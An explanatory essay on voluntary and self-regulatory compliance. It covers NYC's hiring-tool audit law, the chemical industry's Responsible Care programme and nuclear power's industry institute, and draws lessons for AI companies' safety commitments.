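Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless they meet three conditions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and the employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool.

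The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it recommends 50% of men and 30% of women for interview, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The employer has to publish this number, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum. (Other laws do prohibit discrimination.)

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports tested the law by having 155 student investigators check what 391 employers had posted. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

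Those figures do not prove that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

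An employer that uses software to score every CV can conclude that the law does not apply, and post nothing, if it decides that its recruiters give more weight to work experience than to the scores. An outsider looking at its website cannot tell whether the employer has made that decision, has no such software, or is breaking the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that, in practice, job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

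The city's enforcement agency could require employers to answer questions that an outsider could not, but it seldom did. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the agency examined 32 companies and found one compliance problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

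The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Some complaints may never have reached it. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right place. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never mentioned it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

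Britain's register of government algorithms did better without any fines, because the government specified which departments had to publish records and by when. The two cases differ in many ways, and an important one is that a government can give its own departments orders. Still, they suggest that a clear scope and someone who follows up may matter more than whether a duty is legally binding.

### The free-rider problem

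Voluntary programmes are vulnerable to free riding. When one company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, safety spending by any company benefits every company in the industry, including those that spend nothing.

Suppose there are ten AI companies, and each can spend 5 on safety. Each company's spending is worth 1 to every company in the industry, itself included, because the public trusts them all a little more. If all ten spend, each pays 5, receives 10 and comes out 5 ahead. But a company that drops out saves 5 and loses only the 1 it would have received from its own spending. Each company therefore has a reason to drop out, although all ten would be worse off if they all did.

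A very large company may be an exception. If it received 6 of the 10 units of benefit from its own spending, it would gain by spending 5 even if no other company spent anything. This is one reason industry leaders start voluntary programmes and smaller companies stay out.

Other companies may join without doing the work that membership requires. Membership can reassure customers, and after an accident a company can use it as evidence that it was not careless. If nobody checks whether members do the work, a company does best by joining and spending nothing on it.

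Now suppose the association expels the cheats it catches. A company still saves 4 by cheating, but risks losing 8. If *p* is its chance of being caught, it does better to comply only when

8*p* > 4

or when the chance is above one half. Inspections alone would not be enough, because a company that is caught has to lose something. Nor would a threat of expulsion if the association rarely looked.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that companies with poor records may gain the most from joining a self-regulation program, since they most need the protection it offers. AI companies may instead sign principles because they already follow them, so comparing signatories with other companies can make the principles look more or less effective than they are.

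### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best-known test of these ideas. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

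Members agreed to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like most AI commitments, the codes dealt with procedures, not results. They called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but each company decided how much. Companies assessed their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive, which nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members called this system a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association did not expel anyone for failing to comply in the first decade.

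*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies to find out whether it reduced pollution. The study used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American plants have to report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by its toxicity:

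weighted emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical × its toxicity weight)

The weights came from the size of spill that triggers emergency action. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Large plants and certain types of production pollute more. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and its part of the industry, and subtracted this from its actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than similar plants. They then combined the results for each company's plants and measured how much the company improved from year to year.

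Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and type of production. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, so the program could have looked like a success if the association had published only its members' progress.

The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. But none of the analyses found that members improved faster.

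Later research tried to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join, but would not by itself reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

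On average, participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The earlier version found increases of 7–9% in several analyses and no significant change in others, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In both versions, participation did not reduce pollution on average.

The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Another method also showed a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

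A likely explanation is that accidents hurt the companies themselves by destroying equipment, stopping production and attracting news coverage, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies may be better at keeping promises that protect their own business, such as securing unreleased model weights, than promises that mainly benefit other people, such as explaining a decision to a rejected applicant.

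Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one company did less harm to other companies after the programme began. Companies can evidently benefit from a voluntary programme even when it doesn't reduce pollution, so their enthusiasm for one is weak evidence that it works.

### Adding outside certification

The association later changed the programme to require outside certification from 2005. Critics of voluntary AI commitments recommend a similar measure, and the White House accord promises one, but certification made no measurable difference in the chemical industry.

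Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect. Both studies cover the same programme and share two researchers, so they are not fully independent.

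Andrew King was more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that the industry had responded constructively to his research with Lenox and that the changes seemed to have had a positive effect. But the article he cited on members' environmental management appeared in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it could hardly have measured the results.

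One possible reason for the lack of effect is that the auditors certify management systems. A plant can have excellent procedures for setting pollution targets and still choose modest ones. Audits under the White House accord could have the same problem.

But certification sometimes works. ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than others, even after accounting for their past records and their decision to join. All were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act, so government regulators were already watching them.

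### When voluntary programmes worked

Regulators seem to play an important part in whether companies keep voluntary commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied facilities that had committed to regulate themselves under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Frequent inspection may therefore work better than pressing a reluctant company to make a commitment.

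Companies that had often broken the rules were less likely to keep their commitments. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found a similar pattern among facilities that promised to look for and report their own violations. Those with clean records later had fewer toxic releases, but there was no evidence that those with poor records did. Voluntary programmes thus seem to have the least effect on the companies that most need to improve.

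*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* found that companies that joined an agreement at the start were more likely to make real changes than late joiners, which were more likely to comply only symbolically. The first signatories of the White House commitments also scored higher than later ones, but probably for other reasons.

Expulsion may help keep out companies that want only the label. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, and Lenox reports that those with a history of expelling members had not attracted the worst polluters. The researchers suspected that expulsion was the reason, but four programmes are too few to be sure.

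Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and Joseph Rees argued in a 1994 book that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute assessed plants itself, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if an operator ignored the institute. King and Lenox write that the institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

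| | Nuclear power | Responsible Care before certification | White House accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | A small group | About 180 | Six |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Ordinary | Intense |
| Who checks | The industry's institute, with a regulator behind it | Each company checks itself | Auditors that the companies hire |
| Most severe penalty | The regulator can close the plant | Expulsion, not used | None |

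A handful of companies build the most capable AI models and, as in nuclear power, each has reason to fear a disaster at another. Their small number also helps, because the free-rider problem is easier to solve when the members of a group can watch each other and each receives a larger share of the benefit.

Competition makes voluntary compliance harder in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear operator lost little if another plant ran more cheaply, but an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. The companies most likely to ignore a commitment may also be outside the programme, in another country or among developers of open models, so the threat of expulsion would not affect them.

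Regulation could make up for some of this. The European AI Office can now act a little like the nuclear regulator, since it has access to evidence and can impose a serious fine. California's attorney general can hold a company to its own framework, although the fines are small.

AI also lacks anything like the Toxics Release Inventory, for which a law made every sizeable plant, inside or outside the Responsible Care programme, report the same chemicals each year. Without those reports, researchers could not have shown that the programme was not reducing pollution. California will publish summaries of AI safety incidents, but Skadden notes that they will be anonymised and aggregated. Researchers will not be able to use them to compare companies that keep their voluntary commitments with companies that don't.
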